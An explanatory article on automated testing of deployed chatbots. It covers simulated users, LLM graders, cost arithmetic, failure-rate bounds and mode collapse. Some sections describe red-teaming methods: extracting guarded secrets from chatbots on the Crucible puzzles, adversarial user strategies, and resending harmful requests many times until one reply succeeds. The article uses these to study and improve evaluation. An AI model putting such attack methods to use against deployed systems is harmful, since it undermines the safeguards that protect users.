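# Automated testing of deployed chatbots in place of human evaluators: scale, variety and cost

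## What is automated testing of a deployed chatbot?

Automated testing of a deployed chatbot uses software to think of a situation, talk to the chatbot as a user in that situation would, and decide whether the replies were good enough. People used to do this work, but now it is often done by a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. The same kind of program writes the chatbot's replies. Companies test this way before they release a new version, while auditors and academic researchers test from outside the company, on products that people already use.

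People still test chatbots by hand. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project had posed as teenagers to see how competing chatbots handled suicide, drugs and sex.

### The three jobs of a human evaluator

A human evaluator starts by inventing scenarios, each describing who the user is, what they want and in what setting. For a bank's chatbot, the user might be a widow who needs to close her late husband's account and has never heard the word "probate". If no scenario triggers a fault, the evaluator will miss it, however well they do everything else.

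The next step is to hold the conversation, which is a separate task because many faults show up only after several exchanges. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) gives an example from a chatbot in commercial use. The user asks which of several options has the highest score and gets the right answer. The user then asks the chatbot to apply that option to a project, and the chatbot replies that the user can configure it in the settings panel. A check of the first answer alone would miss this failure. In Maiorano's tests, it happened in 23% of the scenarios where the user wanted first to learn something and then to act on it.

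The last job is judging: reading the finished conversation and deciding whether anything went wrong, what, and how badly.

Testers can automate any one of these jobs and leave the rest to people, or automate them all. Giebisch, Friedl and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Factual Benchmarking for In-Car Conversational Systems using Large Language Models*, used language models to judge an in-car assistant's answers against the vehicle's manual, and compared the verdicts with an expert evaluation. Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné (2025), in *ChatChecker*, automated every job, with a separate component for each. One component writes personas, which are descriptions of invented people. Another plays those people in conversation with the target, the chatbot under test. A third looks for breakdowns, and a fourth rates the whole conversation. A language model that plays the user is called a simulated user,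 and one that scores conversations is called a grader (much of the literature calls it an "LLM judge").

Automated testing is commonly combined with human review. Maiorano describes an emerging practice in which simulated users produce conversations in bulk, fixed rules handle the checks that can be written as rules, graders screen the rest and people verify at the end. People therefore usually still read some of the output in "automated" testing, and it is hard to assess a claim that machines can replace human evaluators without knowing which job the claim is about.

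### From scripted users to language models

Programs that play the user are much older than ChatGPT. Mayr and colleagues cite one from 2007, which worked with the abstract content of a message rather than its wording. Rule-based simulators of this kind were still in use in 2022, when researchers at the software company Salesforce described BotSIM, a tool for testing customer-service bots. According to Salesforce AI Research's *BotSIM*, they built it because chatting with bots by hand was slow and expensive and still missed much of the variety in how customers phrase things.

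*BotSIM* (Wang, Joty and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool of the same name that tests chatbots with a simulated user. The chatbots follow a flow set by their designers, such as asking for a case number and then an email address. BotSIM reads that design and builds a table that links each bot message to its meaning, so that "May I get your email?" counts as a request for an email address. The simulated user has a goal, which is a list of the facts needed for one task, filled with made-up values. Rules choose which fact to give next, and a template turns it into a sentence. The conversation ends when the task is complete or an error occurs.

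BotSIM also automated part of the work of inventing test messages. For one bot with six kinds of request, a paraphrasing model turned 900 sample sentences into more than 10,000. BotSIM tentatively identified which bot messages meant that the bot had recognized the request or finished the task, but a person had to check these before any test ran.

Wang, Joty and colleagues concede that templated replies may sound unnatural, and a simulator that relies on a table of expected messages is of little use for testing a chatbot that can say anything. Researchers next trained neural networks on recorded dialogues, and from about 2023 they began instructing general-purpose language models to act as the user. In *Leveraging Large Language Models as Simulated Users for Initial, Low-Cost Evaluations* (2024), a paper from a November 2023 workshop, ChatGPT played the user in tests of conversations that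 designers had scripted. The study automated only the conversations and left automatic analysis of the results to future work. Toolkits also adopted this method. The first version of UserSimCRS, software for testing chatbots that make recommendations, had only rule-based users. *UserSimCRS v2* (2025) added two kinds of language-model user, one of which decides separately at each turn whether to continue the conversation.

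The Oslo paper found GPT-4 far better than GPT-3.5 at playing a user, but both models are now several generations old. Neither that paper nor the BotSIM experiments are evidence of how well a current model plays a user or how many faults it finds.

### The product is more than the model

When someone types a question into a consumer chatbot, the company's servers route it to one of several models. The choice can depend on the user's subscription or on an experiment running that day. The servers also add instructions that the user does not see, and may add the user's own standing instructions, memories of earlier conversations and web search results. After the model answers, filters may block or change the answer before the interface displays it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from question to displayed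 answer into nine layers. The model is one of them, and outsiders cannot observe several of the others.

A deployed chatbot is the model together with the layers the company adds to it, as users meet it. Many tests reach only the model, through the developer interface (API), which companies sell to programmers and which usually lacks the added layers. Wang, Baumann and colleagues found that accuracy was, on average, 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the website. Mayr and colleagues conclude that when a chatbot is built from several models, tools and databases, its developers have to test the assembled system and not just the model inside it.

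Testing the bare model is still the right choice for some questions. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) concerns AI recommendations to people looking for a home to rent. Its main study deliberately used the developer interface because the question was how a model ranks a fixed list of homes, and in a live product the list changes from day to day. It is a mistake, however, to present a result about a model as a result about an app.

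### One test from start to finish

Suppose a carmaker wants to test the navigation assistant in its electric cars. This invented example follows a procedure that Negi, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) applied to a manufacturer's prototype in *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants*.

A language model writes the scenario used to test the chatbot. For example, a driver in Hamburg at 5:15 pm on a Friday has to be in Lübeck by seven. Her battery is low, so she must charge on the way, and she wants to avoid motorways. If she can only get there in time by motorway, the assistant cannot do everything she asks, and its apparent failure is due to a fault in the scenario. The scenario may also be sound but nearly identical to two hundred others that the same model wrote.

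The simulated user opens by asking for a route to Lübeck that arrives by seven, avoids motorways and includes a charging stop. The assistant proposes a country road with a charging stop in Ahrensburg. When the simulated user also asks for a place to eat, the assistant finds one and switches to a route that arrives at ten to seven but uses the A1, a motorway. A real driver would probably object, but this simulated user thanks the assistant and stops, so the test doesn't show whether the assistant would have corrected itself. A real driver would also have spoken, over road noise. Negi and colleagues send typed text to keep speech-recognition errors out of the results, which is reasonable but means their test cannot catch those errors.

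The replies can be misleading too. If the test bench has no live traffic data, or runs the model without the carmaker's hidden instructions, the replies come from a system that no customer uses. The same messages might also get a better answer on a second run.

Next, the grader reads the conversation. In the procedure of Negi and colleagues it gives 0, 1 or 2 points on each of four qualities: following instructions, handling context, coherence of the plan, and safety. With *T* as the share of the user's goals that the assistant met, and with the equal weights that they used, the score is

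(*d*₁/2 + *d*₂/2 + *d*₃/2 + *d*₄/2 + *T*) / 5

and a conversation passes at 0.75 or above. Say that the Hamburg conversation gets 0 for instructions, 1 for context, 2 for the plan and 2 for safety, and that the assistant met three of four goals. The score is 0.65, a fail. Had the grader been a little kinder and given 1 for instructions, the score would have been exactly 0.75, and an assistant that put the driver on the motorway against her wishes would have passed. Differences of that size are ordinary. The grader that Negi and colleagues chose gave the same points as a human rater about 77% of the time, and human raters agreed with one another about 75% of the time. There is a worse possibility. If the assistant had offered "a faster route" without naming the road, the text would have contained no visible fault, and a grader with no map could not have found one.

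In the last step, human review, a person opens the failed conversation, looks at a map and decides whether ordinary roads would have been enough. This catches false alarms, but it misses conversations that the grader wrongly passed unless the reviewer also reads a sample of the passes. Reviewers can read only a limited number of conversations. In a study by Negi and colleagues, twelve people scored 37, while the grader alone scored 8,550.

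### Whether it can happen, and how often

The carmaker might want to know whether its assistant can ever send a driver onto a motorway against her instructions, or how many drivers this happens to. These questions need different tests, and people often quote the result of one test as though it answered the other question.

One failing conversation is enough to show that a chatbot can fail, so a tester who wants to know whether it can should search for one. The competition described in *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026) asked entrants for tools that find requests to which a car-manual assistant responds without a safety warning it should give. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) treats the search as an optimisation problem, using a program that varies the content, style and small distortions of a request to find combinations that make the chatbot fail. The program exposed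 up to 4.3 times as many failures as existing methods, but this figure doesn't measure how often users encounter failures.

Negi and colleagues tested the same prototype in two ways, with the same grader and the same pools of opening requests. When the simulated user only pursued its goals, 19.2% of conversations failed. When it also followed adversarial strategies, such as piling up constraints or demanding several stops within tight time limits, 82.7% failed. Poor planning appeared in 0.6% of the plain conversations and 62.3% of the adversarial ones. Their program also switches to another strategy once one has produced its intended fault, which helps to find different faults but makes the counts useless for estimating how common each fault is.

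It would be badly misleading to report that the assistant fails four drivers in five. The real-world rate is not 19.2% either, because the opening requests came from prepared lists and not from a record of what drivers ask. Estimating that rate requires knowing how often each situation occurs in use. If situation *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of real conversations and the product fails in a fraction *fᵢ* of them, the overall failure rate is the sum of *pᵢfᵢ* over all situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that requests for several timed stops make up 2% of real conversations and fail 60% of the time, while everything else fails 5% of the time. The overall failure rate is then about 6%. A test set in which half the scenarios involve timed stops would give 32.5%, even if every verdict were correct.

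Representative samples have the opposite weakness, since they often miss rare faults. If *n* randomly drawn conversations contain no failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Three hundred conversations without a failure therefore rule out only rates above about 1%. A test of that size would miss a fault that occurs in one conversation in ten thousand 97% of the time, yet in a product that holds a million conversations a day, that fault would occur about a hundred times daily.

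ChatChecker partly addresses both aims by generating standard personas for typical use and challenging ones for edge cases. However, a language model generates even the standard personas from a description of the chatbot, so their failure rate is an estimate for typical use only to the extent that they resemble typical users.

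## What does automation save compared with human testers?

Automation makes test conversations cheap. It does much less about the cost of having people read them, and it adds the cost of building the test and keeping it up to date. A simple model separates these items:

total cost = setup + (conversations × cost of each) + (transcripts that people read × cost of reading each)

Setup covers collecting or generating the scenarios, connecting the software to the target and checking that the grader's verdicts are sensible. Suppose, with invented prices, that a tester runs 10,000 conversations at $0.10 each, including grading, and that people read the 500 transcripts the grader flags, at $5 each. The conversations cost $1,000 and the reading costs $2,500, so human reading accounts for 71% of the total before setup, although people read only one transcript in twenty.

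Cheaper models would reduce the total cost only modestly, because most of it comes from reading flagged transcripts. If the price of a machine conversation fell by 90%, the total would drop from $3,500 to $2,600, and even if conversations were free, the reading would still cost $2,500. Each conversation costs $0.10 to run and, on average, 0.05 × $5 = $0.25 to read, so at these prices reading costs more than running whenever the grader flags more than 2% of conversations. The reading cost also rises in proportion to the number of conversations, so 100,000 conversations would produce 5,000 flagged transcripts that cost $25,000 to read. The tester can save money by reading only a sample of the flagged transcripts, or by grouping similar failures and reading one from each group, but either approach risks overlooking something.

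### What testers actually pay

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) compared the cost of human and simulated users on two tasks: getting help with a mathematics problem and writing a document with an assistant. The human users, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, were paid $20 an hour. Each conversation with a person cost $5.33 for mathematics and $6.50 for documents. When GPT-4o played the user, a conversation cost between $0.02 and $0.17, depending on how elaborate the instructions were. The versions whose results came closest to those of real users cost $0.09 and $0.10, about a sixtieth of the human price.

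Per-conversation prices probably understate the cost of human testers. Dou and colleagues spent about $10,000 on 909 conversations, or $11 each, but their per-conversation prices account for only about $5,400 of that. A budget for human testers should therefore cover more than the time they spend chatting.

Automated testing costs much more when the target is an agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps and uses tools along the way. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 automated tests of agents on coding, web browsing, science and customer service for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. They also cut the time from weeks to hours by spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight such sets of tests at roughly $800. At $1.84 a run, the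 10,000 conversations in the invented example would cost $18,400, and human reading would no longer be the larger cost.

Testers also pay for useless conversations, so Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, estimated the price of a hundred *valid* ones. A conversation was valid if the simulated user conveyed at least 80% of its assigned task, ended the conversation itself, avoided blunders such as copying out its instructions, and wrote in a way that at least one of three automatic detectors classified as human. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol produced valid conversations only 6.7% of the time. One conversation cost about 14 cents in simulator fees, but a hundred valid ones cost $205.20. UserLM-2.0, a small model that Gul and colleagues trained to play users, produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, at an estimated 11 cents per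 hundred valid conversations. This estimate is based on the running cost of the underlying model and excludes training.

GPT-5.6-Sol's biggest problem was sounding like a machine, with only 10.2% of its conversations passing as human. It also failed to end about half of its conversations itself. Someone checking whether a bank's chatbot quotes the right fee may not care how human the simulated user sounds. A usable conversation would then probably cost much less than two dollars, though at least 28 cents if the simulated user still has to end it properly. The stricter standard makes more sense for testing how a chatbot treats a confused or impatient customer. It helps to decide which conversations count before comparing prices.

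### Where the saved hours come from

The savings in working time can look even larger. CRAFT-MD tests medical chatbots by having one language model play the patient and another grade the diagnosis, after which human experts review the results. According to figures Harvard Medical School published in January 2025, the test processed 10,000 conversations in two to three days, plus 15 to 16 hours of expert time. The school estimated that without automation, people would have needed about 500 hours to play the patients and 650 hours to evaluate the conversations.

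That reduces human work by almost 99%, but the simulated patients account for less than half of the reduction. If experts had still evaluated every conversation, the total would have fallen from 1,150 hours to 650, a saving of 43%. The rest of the reduction comes from experts no longer reading most of the conversations. At the school's estimate of nearly four minutes per evaluation, experts can evaluate about 240 conversations in 16 hours, which leaves some 9,760 to the grader. Whether the grader can replace the experts without weakening the test depends on how often it is wrong.

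### What volume buys

The best reason to run thousands of conversations is to find rare failures, or to show that they really are rare. The limit of 3/*n* mentioned earlier comes from a short calculation. If a product fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

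(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. The table lists this limit beside the cost of the conversations, using the invented machine price of $0.10 and the $5.33 Dou and colleagues paid for a conversation with a person.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Cost at $0.10 each | Cost at $5.33 each |
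|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | $10 | $533 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $100 | $5,330 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | $1,000 | $53,300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | $10,000 | $533,000 |

If a fault affects one conversation in a thousand, a hundred test conversations have less than a 10% chance of triggering it at least once, while three thousand have a 95% chance. Few companies would pay people to hold three thousand conversations before every release, but running them automatically costs $300.

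A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*. If the developers then fix the fault, the earlier conversations strictly speaking no longer count as tests of the new version. The developers have to run the whole set again, which is another reason to want cheap conversations.

The calculation holds only if the tests are independent, meaning that once we know the overall failure rate, the result of one test doesn't help us predict the next. Running one scenario a thousand times shows how much the chatbot's replies vary in that situation, but not how it behaves in others. If 10,000 conversations repeat the same 300 situations, as machine-written tests easily can, the real limit may be nearer 1% than 0.03%.

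The mix of tests also has to resemble real use. Suppose that recently bereaved customers account for 1% of a bank's conversations, that its chatbot mishandles every one of them, and that no test scenario includes such a customer. Ten thousand test conversations could then pass without a failure. The tester would report a failure rate below 0.03% when the true rate is 1%, more than thirty times that limit. Running a million more conversations of the same kind would lower the reported limit but still miss these customers. Human testing has the same problem, since a company's own staff are hardly a random sample of its customers.

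Even with a good mix, a grader that misses half of all failures doubles the limit to 6/*n*. If a company restricts how many messages an outside tester can send, the low price of a conversation may not matter.

### People and programs on the same puzzles

None of this shows whether machines find faults that people would have missed. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) tried to compare machines and people directly in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. They used records from Crucible, a public website of security puzzles run by their employer, Dreadnode. In a typical puzzle, the player wins by obtaining a secret piece of text that a chatbot is guarding. Players could type into a chat window or write a program to send the messages. Over 400 days ending in March 2025, 1,674 players made 214,271 attempts at 30 puzzles.

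Players did not declare which method they used, so Mulla and colleagues inferred it from the logs. They first counted sessions with more than 1,000 messages as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. They then used a statistical classifier to sort the less obvious cases and two language models to examine sessions that may have involved a program. One model identified 580 automated sessions and the other 881.

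Players who used any automation on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for players who worked only by hand. However, 187 of the 347 cases that used automation (each case being one player on one puzzle) also involved work by hand. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones.

Players chose for themselves whether to write a program, so the whole gap of 22 percentage points can't be credited to automation. Those who wrote programs were probably more skilled and more persistent than the average player, and might have done better by hand too. But players had little reason to write a program for a puzzle they could solve in five minutes, so the programs probably faced harder puzzles, which would bias the comparison in the other direction.

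The same bias makes the solving times hard to interpret. Successful players took a median of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. Mulla and colleagues say this makes solving by hand about 5.2 times faster, but the ratio of their medians is nearly eight.

They conclude that people do better on puzzles that need a creative leap, and programs on those that need systematic search. This is plausible, but their figures don't show it. People were much faster on one puzzle that they class as systematic search, taking 3.9 minutes against 25.8 for programs. Their main example of programs being faster, at 82 minutes against 167, is a puzzle that nobody solved by hand, according to their table of results. People had the higher success rate on 5 of the 30 puzzles, but so few players had used automation on some of these (about four on one puzzle and two on another) that the differences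 could easily be chance.

A more basic difficulty is that automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that success rates from red teaming often cannot support the comparisons people draw from them, and unequal numbers of tries are one of their main reasons. They discuss a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 tries at each goal and needed only one to work, while the older method had a single try.

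If one try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. For *p* = 1% and *K* = 392, this is 98%. A method that works on 1% of tries can therefore look about three times as good, when given 392 tries, as a method that works 31% of the time on the first try.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone can achieve. They took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods and sent each one, unaltered, fifty times to a model from that comparison. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, though success was judged slightly differently. They also found that some requests in the collection were supposed to be harmful but plainly weren't, such as a question about using adult dating apps. We learn little about safety from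 a high success rate on such requests. We also can't compare two systems' success rates if the grader makes more mistakes on one than on the other.

Chouldechova and colleagues take their examples from other studies, but their point about repeated tries applies fully to Crucible. About 2% of attempts on the site succeeded overall. If every attempt had that same chance, eight attempts would succeed at least once 15% of the time, and 472 attempts practically always. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and players could come back for further sessions. Still, the programs made about sixty times as many attempts per session, so their 22-point lead is not evidence that they were cleverer. Crucible judges success better than most of the studies Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, because the site confirmed each win with a digitally signed code rather than relying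 on a grader who could make mistakes.

Automation is designed to make many attempts, which matters to a company that wants to know whether anyone can extract a secret. Such a company cares about what it can find within its budget, not about which tester is more skilled per attempt. At the prices Dou and colleagues paid, $5.33 buys one conversation with a person or about 59 with a simulated user. If each conversation had a 2% chance of exposing the fault, the 59 simulated ones would together have about a 70% chance. A person would have to be about 35 times as likely to expose the fault per conversation to match that, excluding the cost of reading the transcripts. A fair comparison would give both sides the same budget, but Mulla and colleagues report attempts and minutes, not costs.

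The Crucible result also applies to a kind of fault that is easy to check automatically. A player either has the secret or doesn't, so a program can determine at once whether to keep going. A program gets no such clear signal when a chatbot gives a grieving customer a correct but heartless answer.

### Testing every new version

Automation also makes it practical to repeat the same test whenever the product changes. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, followed a marketing-analytics assistant through four weeks of development, before it had any outside customers. Each time the developers merged a change into the main version, software ran a set of prepared questions through the assistant, and the results determined whether that version could go forward. The test ran 38 times, covering more than 20 internal releases.

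An automated run of 133 questions took about 13 minutes. If a person needed three minutes per question, the same run would take nearly seven hours, too long to repeat after every change. Automation still required ongoing work, as the team expanded the original bank of 59 questions with cases from staff use, earlier failures and deliberate attempts to make the assistant fail.

The gate used five measures: how many tasks the assistant completed, whether it kept track of earlier turns in research conversations, how long its slowest replies took, how it handled unsafe requests, and how often it cited a source when an answer needed one. A version that missed the target on any measure was to wait for a person's decision, and one that fell below 70% of a target was to be rejected outright.

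The gate rejected two versions, in the first two runs, because only half of the answers that needed a source cited one. According to Maiorano, conventional software tests would have passed both. The gate then passed all 36 remaining runs and never referred a decision to a person. The rejections were useful, but they are weak evidence for the gate as a whole. Both came from the same measure and may well reflect a single fault. Removing the safety measure would have changed no decision, and the score for keeping track of earlier turns was 100% in every run. Maiorano also reports that no later run led to a rejection after a version had passed, but this is limited reassurance because the same gate made both judgements.

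To see what the gate had missed, Maiorano gave 60 individual answers, 20 that it had failed and 40 that it had passed, to two people and a separate grader, none of whom saw the gate's verdicts. The grader rejected 9 of the 40 passes. Some of these answers broke off in the middle, and others named product features that did not exist, gave a stock reply to a specific question or were in the wrong language. Any customer would notice these faults. The grader also accepted 13 of the 20 answers that the gate had failed. Nine of them had failed only for being slow, which nobody can see from the text.

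The two people agreed with each other on 83% of the answers, but with the gate on only 67% and 63%. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.17 between the gate and the first person and 0.00 between the gate and the second. Sixty answers are too few to estimate how many faults the gate lets through in general, but they are enough to confirm that the time set aside for reading has to cover a sample of the answers it passes.

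Maiorano's study had no human testers working alongside the gate, so it doesn't show how many of these faults people would have caught or what their testing would have cost.

Results from repeated runs are also hard to interpret. The share of completed tasks drifted down over the four weeks, though it never fell below 91.5%. Maiorano attributes this to the harder questions the team kept adding, but concedes that only a fixed set of questions could distinguish the effect of harder tests from that of a worse product. A team can keep one set of questions unchanged for comparison and add new questions to another.

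### The people who do the testing

Some testing is so unpleasant that it would be worth automating even if that saved no money. For one Meta project, for example, contractors working through a company called Covalen posed as teenagers. They opened accounts with false birthdates, sent prompts and pictures to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. WIRED uncovered the project, and other outlets reported on it in June 2026. One round, finished in August 2025, involved more than 45,000 prompts. Constantin describes one spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts, including hundreds about suicide and self-harm and hundreds more about eating disorders, many in the voice of a child in crisis.

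Ticong (2026) reports in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* that the pictures included knives and nooses. Some workers worried that sexual prompts involving minors could produce material with legal consequences. One former worker described seeing "a lot of things I wish I hadn't".

Meta called the project responsible and standard for the industry. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the organisation Humane Intelligence, reviewed sample prompts and disagreed. She thought months of large-scale testing through fake children's accounts went beyond what the industry normally does. None of the three companies whose chatbots were tested knew about it. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* adds that Character.AI considered the testing a breach of its terms, while Google said it could not tell from the available information whether there had been a breach.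 The documents WIRED saw do not show what Meta did with the replies, so we don't know which faults the testing uncovered or whether automated testing would have found them.

Software could have sent the prompts and filled in the spreadsheets, but the objection to fake accounts would still have applied, and people would still have been exposed to some of the material. In the invented example at the start of this section, a person reads the 500 transcripts that the grader picked out as probable failures instead of dealing with 10,000 conversations. If the subject is self-harm, that person works fewer hours but sees more of the worst material in each hour.

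In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) object that automation can also damage the skill that testing depends on. They draw on the example of content moderation, the work of finding and removing harmful posts on social media. Platforms automated much of this work to cut costs and handle more posts. They say it remains unclear whether moderation became more effective, while moderators came under pressure to work faster without more support. The software also flagged harmless posts, which gave people extra work and distracted them from harmful ones.

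Content moderators learn to recognise difficult cases by handling many cases over time. Zhang and colleagues fear that if testing follows the path of content moderation, companies will treat testers' time as an expense to minimise, and testers will lose their expertise and their ability to supervise the machines. They are wary even of the argument that automation protects workers' welfare, because presenting moderators mainly as victims strengthened the case for replacing them, when better working conditions might have helped them more.

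These arguments rely on analogy. Zhang and colleagues did not measure any tester's skill before and after automation, and flagging posts on a platform is a different job from inventing situations that a chatbot might handle badly. The worry about supervision still seems well founded, because someone has to notice when a grader passes answers describing product features that don't exist, and a person who no longer talks to the product is poorly equipped to do so.

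The usual reply is that automation frees testers for harder work. Zhang and colleagues partly agree. They would have machines flag obvious violations and generate variations on expert-written prompts, and leave subtle judgements to people. They also suggest ways to protect testers without replacing them, such as software that redraws disturbing pictures in a less realistic style, or training that introduces harmful material gradually. Mulla and colleagues likewise recommend that people look for promising ideas and programs work through the variations. Their own data offer little support for this division of labour, since cases that combined manual and automated work did worse than purely automated ones. However, some players may have turned to a program only after failing by hand, which would lower the results for the combined cases.

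Whether testers move on to harder work depends on what their employer pays them to do. The cost model includes reading flagged transcripts but not inventing new situations or talking to the chatbot without a script, so a manager who pays only for what the model includes will leave testers with only the reading. Two hundred conversations held by people, at the $11 each that Dou and colleagues spent, would add $2,200 to the hypothetical bill of $3,500.

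## Why do machine-written tests repeat themselves?

When someone asks a language model for many different outputs, it tends to repeat a few typical ones. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the statistical term for the most common value in a set. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), five separate requests for a joke about coffee produce the same joke. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that models also reuse certain names for invented people, such as Elara for Google's Gemma models. A tester who asks a model for a thousand bank customers may therefore get the same few many times over.

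Researchers disagree about how severe the problem is. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and found that one model's answers to the same request typically had a similarity above 0.8 out of 1. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the study compared these answers with answers to *unrelated* requests. By that comparison, a thousand people describing a lost bank card would also sound alike. Much of the measured sameness comes from answering the same request, though some remains after a fairer comparison. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that some models are too varied on some datasets. Testers should therefore measure the variety of their own scenarios before assuming it is high or low.

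### Training that favours the typical

Once a language model has learned to predict text, companies usually train this base model further on human ratings, so that highly rated answers become more likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better. They write the reward for an answer *y* to a request *x* as

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_true(*x*, *y*) + α log π_ref(*y* | *x*) + ε

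Here *r*_true is the answer's real quality, π_ref is the probability the base model gives it, ε is noise, and α measures how much raters favour the typical. The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. It was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so raters found the more typical answer more helpful.

Training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. Among equally good answers, the trained model's probabilities are then proportional to

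π_ref(*y* | *x*)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Since γ is greater than 1, more probable responses gain on less probable ones. Suppose a base model asked for a bank scenario chooses among five equally useful ones with probabilities of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. The least probable is a widow closing her late husband's account. With γ = 5, the probabilities become about 64%, 26%, 8%, 2% and 0.3%. The widow scenario now appears about once in 380 times instead of once in ten, although nobody judged it to be worse.

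The penalty at least preserves some variety. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains that if training maximised reward alone, the optimal model would always give the single highest-scoring output, even if training had explored every possible output.

The examples a model is trained on can also reduce its variety, as human ratings do. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed versions of the open model Olmo 3 through several stages of training. One version learned to reason step by step from examples written by just two other models, and lost 62% of its variety of meaning at that stage, before any training on preferences. A version trained on broader examples lost 38% at the same stage and another 23 percentage points during preference training. Both ended with little more than a third of the base model's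 variety.

Some of that lost variety was worthless because it came from the base model making more kinds of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, the share of the loss that remained ranged from 38% on one set of programming tasks to 83% on a set of instructions with checkable requirements. The versions that lost variety also wrote better stories than the base model in more than 97% of comparisons. So testers can't simply switch to a base model, which might write more varied scenarios but also more that make no sense.

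### Separate requests with no memory

A person writing a 200th scenario remembers at least some of the previous 199, but a model that receives each request separately has no record of its earlier answers, so every request starts from the same probabilities. In the bank example, a thousand requests would produce about 640 copies of the most common scenario and two or three scenarios with the widow. The tester would need about 1,140 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the widow at least once, compared with 29 from the base model.

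Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, call this repetition cross-batch mode collapse. They asked two models for packaging ideas, exam questions and writing prompts. When the requests were separate, the ideas fell into 2 to 17 clusters, depending on the run. A method whose steps included comparing new ideas with stored earlier ones reliably produced 17 or 18 clusters.

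The model may well be able to describe the situations that it fails to produce. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes earlier work in which models kept giving the same answer when asked to draw one item at random, yet could correctly describe the full range of probabilities in a single reply. A tester who reads such a description could easily overestimate how much the model's answers would vary over a thousand separate requests.

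### Why raising the temperature is a weak remedy

Most programming interfaces for language models have offered a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters the output. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing at random according to its probabilities. As *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) sets out, a temperature *t* replaces each probability *Q*(*x*) with

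*Q*(*x*)^(1/*t*) / Σ *Q*(*xᵢ*)^(1/*t*)

A temperature of *t* = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher values make them more equal. A temperature of 5 would cancel γ = 5 if it acted on whole scenarios, but it acts on single tokens. At any point in a sentence most of the possible tokens are nonsense, so making the probabilities more equal makes nonsense more likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most likely next word has a probability of 90%, nine other sensible words have 1% each, and 100,000 senseless tokens share the last 1%. At a temperature of 2, the combined probability of the senseless tokens rises to 94% because there are so many of them, although each one is still very unlikely. The nine sensible alternatives, which the tester wanted more of, fall from 9% to less than 3%.

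Banayeeanzade and colleagues found this pattern in the 14 real models they studied, where sensible tokens were often mixed with senseless ones far down the ranking. Software can discard the lowest-ranked tokens before choosing, but a cut-off strict enough to exclude the nonsense often removes good alternatives too. The loss compounds as the text gets longer. For a simplified model in which probabilities fall by a constant ratio, they prove that as the tolerance for nonsense approaches zero, the share of valid outputs in effective use is at most about 2⁻ᵐ, where *m* is the number of points at which the text could validly go more than one way. With ten such points, that is less than 0.1%.

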